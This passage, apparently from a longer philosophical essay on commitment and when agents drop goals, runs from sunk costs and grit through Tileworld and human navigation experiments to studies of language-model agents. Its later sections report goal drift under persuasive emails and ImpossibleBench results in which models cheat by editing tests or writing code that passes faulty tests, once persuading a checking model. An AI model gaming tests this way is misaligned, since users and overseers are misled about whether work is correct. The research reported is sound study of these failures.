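A **sunk cost** is one that the agent has already incurred and cannot recover. Suppose the robot has used 60 units of battery power digging for a sample worth 40 units. If it needs 30 more to finish, it should continue, because the sample is worth more than that, even though the total used will be 90. If it needs 50 more, it should stop. The 60 units already used matter only because they may have reduced the digging left to do.

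The view that desires explain persistence seems to get this right, because the robot desires the sample, and digging does not make the sample more valuable. An intention looks riskier, since a robot that resists reconsidering might keep digging after the sample is no longer worth the effort. Bratman's defenders can answer that an intention should make an agent slow to reconsider but still able to, and that learning the task will take more effort than expected is a good reason to reconsider. An intention also doesn't have to become harder to reconsider as the agent puts in more effort.

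But desires can lead to the same mistake. A student who has spent four years on a doctorate she no longer cares about may want those years not to have been wasted. If finishing would satisfy that desire, the desire gives her a supporting reason to finish. Someone who thinks it is irrational to finish for this reason has to criticise the desire itself, and the three dropping conditions give no grounds for doing so. A designer can avoid the problem by not giving a robot such a desire.

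### Grit and hopeful beliefs

The second dropping condition depends on what the agent believes about its chances, and people who persevere may judge their chances differently from people who quit. Psychologists use *grit* to mean the ability to persevere with difficult, long-term goals. Morton and Paul argue in *Grit* that grit is more than willpower, because people often quit when they lose confidence that further effort will succeed. In an earlier draft, Paul and Morton (2016) give the examples of failing a physical test and being rejected by yet another journal. Some people take these setbacks as strong evidence that they lack the ability to succeed. Those who persevere tend to take the same setbacks less seriously, a tendency Morton and Paul call *epistemic resilience*.

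They think this can be rational up to a point. A gritty person needs more evidence than an impartial observer would before she lowers her expectations. If the evidence allows more than one reasonable response, she may choose the one that helps her keep going.

To see how this could work, suppose Ines has sent a paper to ten journals and all of them have rejected it. She was originally 80% confident that the paper was good. She knows that a journal accepts a weak paper only 2% of the time, but she isn't sure how often it accepts a good one. Call this chance a. Her confidence that the paper is good should now be

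0.8 × (1 − a)¹⁰ / [0.8 × (1 − a)¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.98¹⁰].

Suppose that 20% and 10% are both reasonable estimates of a.

| | If a is 20% | If a is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ines's confidence that the paper is good | 34% | 63% |
| Chance that the next journal accepts it | 8% | 7% |
| Chance that at least one of the next twenty accepts it | 56% | 68% |

If journals reject most good papers, ten rejections are weak evidence that her paper is bad. She can therefore stay more confident in it if she estimates that a journal accepts a good paper only 10% of the time. On that estimate, the next journal is slightly less likely to accept her paper, but she has a better chance of an acceptance if she is willing to try twenty more. She can use this estimate without ignoring any of the rejections or miscalculating.

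Ines does not yet have to believe that the paper will never be published, whichever estimate she uses. A fanatically committed agent in her position would therefore keep submitting it, perhaps to hundreds of journals. But Ines cares whether the chance of publication is still worth the effort, which Cohen and Levesque's second condition does not take into account.

The obvious objection is that Ines is biased. The rejections have not changed how often journals accept good papers, and if she prefers the lower estimate because it lets her continue, her desire to publish is influencing her beliefs, which looks like wishful thinking. Morton and Paul can reply that she does not treat her desire as evidence. It only affects her choice between two estimates that the evidence permits. If she had discovered that journals accept 20% of good papers, she would have to use that figure.

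This reply is convincing only if Ines is consistent. *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) raises a difficulty for *Grit* here, which is how to coordinate an agent's deliberation before she commits to a goal with her deliberation afterwards. Suppose a colleague with an identical paper and the same ten rejections asks Ines whether to begin another round of twenty submissions, and the work is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60%. If Ines uses 20% for her colleague and 10% for herself, she will advise the colleague not to start while continuing herself. They differ only in that Ines has already committed to her goal, which doesn't affect what journals do. She could avoid the inconsistency by choosing an estimate before her first submission and using it for everyone. But then the estimate would no longer depend on her commitment, and that dependence was what made her reasoning gritty.

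*No Grit Without Freedom* argues that Morton and Paul neglect the agent's freedom, and suggests that the rationality of grit is a form of practical rationality. This is partly right, because whether Ines sends out the paper again is up to her, so she has to decide it rather than predict it. She could also use the less hopeful estimate and still continue, if publishing matters so much to her that a 56% chance is worth twenty submissions. Her persistence would then depend on how much she wants to succeed, and she would not need to adjust her beliefs.

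The best practical argument for epistemic resilience is that people may find it hard to keep working without a hopeful view of their chances. This doesn't obviously apply to an artificial agent, because its designer can make it persist at a 56% chance without making it believe that the chance is 68%. Even for people, Morton and Paul say, the rationality of resilient reasoning depends partly on whether someone faces severe material scarcity or oppression. If Ines had no savings and needed a publication to keep her job, an overly hopeful estimate could make her lose months in which she might have found other work.

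## Experiments on persistence and reconsideration

The designer of an artificial agent has to decide how persistent to make it. An agent wastes effort on goals no longer worth pursuing if it reconsiders too rarely, and on thinking if it reconsiders too often. Computer scientists began to measure this trade-off in simulations in the early 1990s.

### The Tileworld

In 1990, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced the Tileworld, the simulated grid that Simari and Parsons also used. In the full version, the agent scores by taking tiles to holes while avoiding obstacles. The researcher sets how quickly objects appear and disappear. They change while the agent is thinking as well as while it is moving, so an agent that takes too long to choose the best hole may find that the hole has gone.

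In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents with cautious ones. As Schut and Wooldridge explain in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, a *bold* agent does not reconsider its intentions until it has carried out its plan, while a *cautious* agent reconsiders at every opportunity. To include agents between these extremes, Kinny and Georgeff measured boldness by how many steps of its plan an agent takes before reconsidering. They measured the rate of change by how fast the world's clock ran compared with the agent's, and effectiveness by the agent's score as a fraction of the maximum possible score. When the world changed slowly, bold agents did better because cautious ones kept stopping to reconsider plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared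 or a better one had appeared.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the test in a richer Tileworld. In the original, a hole was worth the same however the agent filled it, so there was little to deliberate about. In the new version, the agent scores more if the tile's shape matches the hole's. It also has to maintain its fuel supply, and it can build stockpiles of tiles as well as fill holes. It can carry several tiles at once, but doing so burns fuel faster.

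Pollack's agents used a *filter*, which screens out new options that conflict with goals the agent has already adopted. Nadia does something similar when she turns down a skiing weekend without comparing it with a flat. A new option can get past the filter if it looks important enough. Pollack tested 14 strengths of commitment at 11 rates of change and ran 51 trials of each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 clock ticks, and the agent took one tick to move one unit of distance.

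More committed agents tended to score higher, up to a point beyond which extra commitment made no difference. The gap between the most and least committed agents was modest and depended on how fast the world changed. A gap more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance. The ratio of the gap to its standard error was 1.1 in the slowest world, rose to 7.0 at the seventh of the 11 rates of change, and fell to 0.7 in the fastest.

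Pollack explains the rise and fall by two effects that both grow with the rate of change. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has plenty of time to consider them, so a filter saves it little time. As the world speeds up, the filter saves more time, and that time matters more. But the agent can also complete a smaller share of its possible tasks, so missing a good opportunity does more harm. In the fastest world, both agents completed only a few tasks and scored about equally badly.

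Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack never found that commitment did harm, even at high rates of change. This may be because they tested different kinds of commitment. A filter makes an agent ignore new options, but it need not stop the agent noticing that its current plan has failed. A bold agent that reconsiders nothing until the end of its plan will ignore both new options and failure. If this is right, a designer should let an agent notice failure immediately, even if it rarely looks for better options.

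### Agents that choose when to reconsider

Kinny and Georgeff fixed each agent's boldness before it entered the Tileworld. This is a problem if the designer does not know how quickly the agent's world will change. Schut and Wooldridge therefore let the agent decide, on each pass through its control loop, whether to reconsider or take the next step of its plan.

They adapt a method from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treat thinking as an action with its own benefits and costs. The benefit of thinking is that it may lead to a better action, and its cost is the time it takes. In words, the rule is

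value of reconsidering = expected utility of the action it would lead to − expected utility of the next planned action − cost of the time.

The agent reconsiders if this value is positive and otherwise acts. Reconsidering is worthwhile only if it might change the agent's intentions, because otherwise the first two terms cancel and only the penalty for reconsidering remains.

Suppose that an agent is walking towards a hole, and that at each step there is a 2% chance that a better hole appears, worth 10 points more. Stopping to look costs 1 point. After *n* steps, the chance that a better hole has appeared is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, so the agent should look once

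10 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ) > 1.

This is first true after six steps. The agent should look after three steps if the chance is 5% per step, and after eleven if it is 1%, so no fixed number of steps is right for all three worlds.

Schut and Wooldridge report that agents using their method outperformed agents with fixed policies in the Tileworld. But they make the problem easier by assuming that the agent already knows how likely each kind of change in the world is, and that these probabilities stay the same. They also consider only one kind of thinking, which always leads directly to an action. An agent that had to learn how fast its world was changing could make the same mistakes as one with the wrong fixed policy, at least at first.

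### What the Tileworld leaves out

These agents face two of the three dropping conditions. They should give up a hole once they have filled it or it has disappeared. They never face the third condition, in which the supporting reason lapses while the goal is still unachieved and possible, as Nadia's did when she won the lottery. The researcher decides what every hole is worth, and no agent ever stops wanting points. The agents may also do well to abandon a hole when a more valuable one appears, although none of the three conditions requires it.

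The Tileworld measures commitment rather than desire. When a bold agent walks to a hole that is no longer there, the best explanation is a false belief that the agent could have corrected by looking. When a filter makes the agent miss a better hole, the agent has not examined that option closely enough to compare it with its current target. Neither failure is due to a missing desire, since the agent's scoring system already reflects what it would have gained from the other hole.

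A small change to the experiment could test the effect of recording the reasons for a goal. Halfway through a trial, the operator would stop needing round holes filled, but filling them would still earn the same points. An agent that had recorded why it was filling holes could then stop filling the round ones, while an agent whose only goal was to score points would continue. The recorded reason could be the operator's instruction rather than a desire, so the experiment would not test desires specifically.

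### People with two equally good destinations

In the Tileworld, researchers build commitment into the agent. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked in *Intention beyond desire* whether people commit themselves even when no one tells them to and doing so makes them perform worse.

Participants used the arrow keys to move a hungry figure across a grid of 15 by 15 squares. They had to reach either of two restaurants in as few steps as possible. The researchers compared the participants with a purely desire-driven model, a *Markov decision process*. At each square, this model calculates which move has the highest expected total reward and usually makes it, with some random errors. It assigns the same reward to both restaurants and keeps no record of which one it was approaching.

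**Experiment 1** tested whether 50 people would keep to a destination after a setback. They knew that each step carried a 10% chance of the figure drifting to a neighbouring square. In the tenth and final trial, however, the program controlled the drift. It waited until a participant first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, then pushed the figure the opposite way. Each step changes each distance by one, so the other restaurant was now two steps nearer. Of the 50 participants, 35 still went to their original choice, which Cheng and colleagues call *goal perseverance*. The model never did this in 50 simulations, a large difference (Cramér's φ of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1).

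The first nine trials provide a check, because some of the random drifts had a similar effect. When a drift left the two restaurants equally far away, participants kept to their original choice in 30 of 41 trials. When it left the other restaurant nearer, they kept to their original choice in 12 of 14. Participants who had taken longer to reveal their choice were also more likely to keep to it.

**Experiment 2a** gave 20 people a choice of routes. At a crossroads, one path led to only one restaurant and the other left both within reach. The paths were equally good ways to reach a restaurant, so the model had no preference. People took the path with only one destination 65% of the time when they reached the crossroads after two steps, about 86% after four and 80% after six. Cheng and colleagues call this *self-binding*, after Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear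 the Sirens without steering towards them. In a final trial, a drift pushed the participant's figure back to a point equally far from both restaurants. Nineteen of the 20 participants continued to their original choice, compared with 11 of 20 simulations.

**Experiment 2b** repeated the self-binding test online. When the 31 participants in the main group reached the crossroads after four steps, they took the path that led to only one restaurant 64% of the time. When they started at the crossroads, they took it only 34% of the time, which suggests that people prefer to keep their options open until they have had time to decide. Another 30 people saw almost the same maps, with the restaurants moved slightly so that both paths led to both restaurants. They showed no significant preference for either path, so the layout of the barriers does not explain the result.

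**Experiment 3** tested whether people commit to their next destination before reaching the current one. Twenty people played a game like Pac-Man, with two dots on the screen. Whenever a player ate one, another appeared. When the old and new dots were equally far away, the model had no preference, but people chose the old one about 57% of the time. When the old dot was five steps further away, they still chose it in 17% of trials, but when the new dot was five steps further away, they chose it in only 4%. They also set off sooner towards old dots, after 353 milliseconds compared with 405 for new dots when the distances were equal. Cheng and colleagues call this a *temporal leap*, because the player seems to have settled on the old dot while still pursuing another.

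The third experiment is the least convincing. A player has already seen the old dot but has to find the new one, which could explain both the faster start and some of the preference. This explanation does not apply to the first experiment, where both restaurants were visible throughout.

None of the three conditions for dropping a goal applied to participants who kept going after the setback. They had not reached the restaurant, they still could, and they still had a reason to go there, but they had a better alternative. Their failure to switch was not due to a missing desire, because the instructions made the restaurants equally desirable. Commitment is a better explanation than false beliefs about the distances, which are possible in a few cases but would not explain why the errors so consistently favoured the original choice.

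### Whether switching costs could explain the results

A decision theorist can object that the model had no penalty for switching, like the one that could stop the robot from turning back between two rock samples. For people, the penalty would represent the mental effort of switching.

A penalty would explain Experiment 1 if it were usually worth more than two steps. A smaller penalty could explain Experiment 3. In the curve that Cheng and colleagues fitted to the choices in Experiment 3, each extra step to the new dot multiplied the odds of choosing the old one by 1.76. Being the old dot multiplied those odds by 1.59, which is equivalent to about 0.8 of a step. With that penalty and the same amount of randomness, only about a third of the participants in Experiment 1 would have kept to their original restaurant, instead of the 70% who did. A single penalty, measured in steps, therefore does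 not fit both experiments, although they used different people and tasks, and it may be harder to abandon a route one has started than one that is only planned.

Self-binding is harder to explain. People can go directly to their chosen restaurant by either path, so a penalty for switching gives them no reason to avoid the open one. The decision theorist could add a penalty for having to keep thinking about two destinations, which people avoid by taking the other path. That would explain why, after four steps, people prefer the path with one destination, but not why they avoid it at the start. To explain both, the utility function must also include a benefit from keeping options open that shrinks as people make up their minds.

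Cheng and colleagues think mental effort may be part of the explanation but doubt that it is all of it. The maps in Experiments 1 and 3 had no barriers, so working out a new route was easy. They also cite a study that required hardly any planning, in which adults and young children chose between helping two kittens and tended to stick with their choice even after it became the less favourable one. They suggest that people also commit to make their actions easier to predict, for others and for themselves. In a related study, participants were more likely to persevere when somebody was watching. A computer program that inferred the destination from the route also identified it sooner from people's routes than from the model's when the crossroads came after four or six steps.

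A utility function with enough added terms could probably reproduce all these results. But a penalty for switching depends on which restaurant the agent chose earlier, which the original model didn't record. Once the designer adds that record and makes the agent reluctant to change it, the agent has something that works very much like an intention.

The experiments do not show that this reluctance is good for people. A two-step detour carries almost no penalty, and the lab participants in Experiment 1 all received the same bonus. They might have switched more often if the penalty for a detour had been large. Experiment 3 gives some support for this, since participants usually chose the nearer dot when the difference in distance was large.

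### Language-model agents and goal drift

A language-model agent usually receives its goal in a *system prompt*, instructions that the developer places before the rest of the conversation. The model can reread the goal at every step, but it also reads its own earlier actions, which may influence it more than the goal does. Researchers call the tendency to move away from the original goal *goal drift*.

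Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models from 2024 in a simulated investment fund. In one test, they used the system prompt to give the agent the goal of reducing the emissions of the companies it invested in, but instructed it to pursue profit first, as a means to that goal. When the fund reached a certain size, the agent had to notice, sell its high-emission shares and invest in cleaner companies.

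This directly tests two conditions for dropping a goal, because the agent has achieved its temporary goal and the higher goal no longer gives it a reason to pursue profit. The researchers measured two kinds of failure. An agent drifts *through action* if it puts less of its money into clean companies than an agent that had that goal from the start. It drifts *through inaction* if it keeps shares that it should have sold. If the comparison agent invests 80% of its available budget in clean companies and the tested agent invests 60%, the tested agent scores 0.2 for drift through action.

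The longer the agents had pursued profit, the more they drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs and drifted only slightly through inaction, even after 64 rounds. Overall, the agents drifted more through inaction than through action, and were better at buying the right shares than at selling the wrong ones.

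Arike and colleagues then tested whether the agents drifted because the goal had become too distant in a long text. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with one repeated word, keeping the text the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the messages the agent had received but replaced its replies with meaningless sentences. Agents that had seen more of these meaningless replies did worse afterwards. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

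In another test, the agents had one goal throughout, but news reports and emails encouraged them to pursue the opposite one. Final drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and the prompt simply stated it, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent to ignore everything except its goal, greatly reduced drift. Messages were most effective when they appealed to values that developers train models to have. For example, an email saying that higher profits would help pension funds worked better than a blunt demand for profits. None of the conditions for dropping a goal applied, because the agent could still pursue its goal and nobody with authority had cancelled it. Training models to be helpful and harmless plausibly explains some of the drift.

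### Inherited drift

Newer models did much better in the test with emails and news reports. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave seven of them the goal of making profits for 30 rounds, while messages about the environment pressed them to change course. The models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. None drifted, apart from minor fluctuations.

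The researchers then had the models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 rounds. Each new model received the original goal and the full record of what GPT-4o mini had done. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. Models that reason before answering resisted this better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

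Some models seemed to identify the goal correctly but still failed to pursue it. In the hardest version of the test, models took over from GPT-4o mini, which had pursued a temporary goal of cutting emissions for 32 rounds and then for ten more after it should have switched to profit. Most of them identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten rounds.

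These models were not mistaken about which goal was current, but some may have misunderstood what it required. GPT-5-mini also failed to recover fully in the simpler takeover test when the prompt did not explicitly tell it to use the whole budget, including existing shares, but it succeeded with a clearer prompt. As with the lumberjack, an agent needs to know exactly what counts as success. However, Menon and colleagues used the clearer prompt in the hardest test too, and most models still kept the old shares, so ambiguity does not fully explain the failures.

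The models lacked a stable connection between the goal and everything they needed to do to achieve it. A desire could provide this connection, because someone who really wanted the fund to make money would be bothered by shares that did badly, whoever had bought them. But someone who had firmly adopted profit as a goal would also sell those shares, even without caring about profit. A checklist that made the agent compare every share with its current goal could provide the connection too. The prompt already stated the goal, and in the switching tests it also explained what the temporary goal was for, so recording a supporting reason is not enough if the agent does not use the record.

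Menon and colleagues also tested what happens when an instruction changes. After 15 rounds, they edited the system prompt to change the agent's goal from making profits to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models adopted it immediately, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did so when it could reason first. The change is like Bobby's owner cancelling an order, except that nobody told the agent about it. The agent had only a prompt that conflicted with its past behaviour. The researchers could not tell whether the models that failed had overlooked the new goal or had chosen to keep the old one.

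How reliably a model follows its system prompt over a user's request is a poor predictor of whether it will drift. Menon and colleagues tested whether agents drift because they do not treat the system prompt as more important than other messages. They put one goal in the system prompt and had the user ask for the opposite goal immediately afterwards. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, even though it had drifted badly in other tests. The Gemini models usually followed the user, even though they had adopted the edited goal without difficulty.

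The researchers ran similar tests in a simulated emergency department, where the system prompt told the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. The messages urged it to put the sickest patients first instead. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying in each round. Most models followed the prompt, and most recovered well when they took over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they do not rule out that the models favoured one of the goals. An agent that drifts in this simulation treats the sickest people first, so if a model did this because of values it had learned in training, its motive to help patients would count as a failure of persistence.

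These tests used only five or ten runs per condition, and the agent always had to choose between two clearly opposed goals. Developers have since released newer models, which may drift less. The results are better evidence of how drift can happen than of how often it happens now.

### Impossible programming tasks

An agent can also keep working on something it cannot achieve. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested this in *ImpossibleBench* with programming tasks from two existing collections. Such tasks come with automatic tests, which run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. The researchers altered these tests to contradict the written description of what the code should do. In the *one-off* version, they changed an expected result. If the description implied that the answer was 4, for example, the test might require 5. In the *conflicting* version, they kept the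 original test and added one that contradicted it, so an agent could not pass both without cheating.

The instructions told the models to prioritize the description over the tests and not to change the tests. A model could therefore pass only by cheating, either by changing the tests or by writing code that satisfied them but not the description, so the ideal pass rate was zero.

People normally write tests to find out whether code works, so passing them can be seen as a means to an end. When the tests are wrong, an agent should drop the goal of passing them and keep the goal of writing correct code, or stop and report the problem. The thirsty agent made a similar choice when it gave up on soda in order to quench its thirst. A model that cheats instead passes the tests and gives up the goal of writing correct code.

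On the larger software projects, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated in 50% of the conflicting tasks and o3 in 49%. Cheating was much less common on short, self-contained problems, where GPT-5 cheated in 2.9% of the one-off tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

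Small changes to the task had large effects. The strictest prompt told models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, while looser prompts told them only to implement the description and leave the tests alone. The table gives cheating rates on the conflicting tasks.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
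| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | Short problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | Larger projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | Larger projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help | Larger projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help | Larger projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

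The last two rows matter most for dropping conditions. In the main test, the strict prompt told the model to stop if it found a faulty test, but the program running the test did not let the model stop. The program reported each failed attempt and waited for another. When the researchers gave models a phrase that would end the task and call for a person, GPT-5 and o3 cheated far less often, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Agents that could stop also did slightly worse on the original, solvable tasks, though Zhong and colleagues consider this loss small enough to recommend the option.

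Some of the cheating in the main test was therefore due to the task's setup. An agent can recognise that a condition for dropping its goal applies and still continue because it has no way to act on it. The feedback after each failed attempt also encouraged cheating. Averaged over all the models, allowing repeated attempts raised the success rate on the original larger projects from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting versions from 33% to 38%.

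False beliefs explain some of the failures. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to replace outdated settings in a program, but it wrote code that gave those settings priority, as the faulty test required. It said this would keep older programs working, and a second model, which was checking for cheating, accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had misunderstood the task or was making an excuse. But misunderstanding does not easily explain most of GPT-5's cheating. Its cheating rate fell by 45 percentage points when it was given the option to stop, so it could probably recognise many of the faulty tests. Models also cheated more often when the original task was easier, which we would not expect if confusion caused the cheating.

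A training incentive is a better explanation. Developers can train programming models by rewarding them when their code passes tests, and a model trained this way could learn to treat passing as the goal. Zhong and colleagues found that models often cheated more when they had a fuller set of programming tools. The researchers suspect this is because developers train models mostly with such tools, but their evidence is indirect, since they did not train any models. A proper test would be to train two copies of a model, reward only one for reporting faulty tests, and compare how often each cheated.

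A defender of desires could say that the models cheat because they have no desire for the code to work, since a programmer who wanted working software would have no reason to fake a pass. This may be true, but the option to stop greatly reduced cheating in two models without giving either a new desire. If they were indifferent to whether the code worked, it is unclear why they used that option instead of cheating to pass the tests. They might have been following the instruction to report errors.
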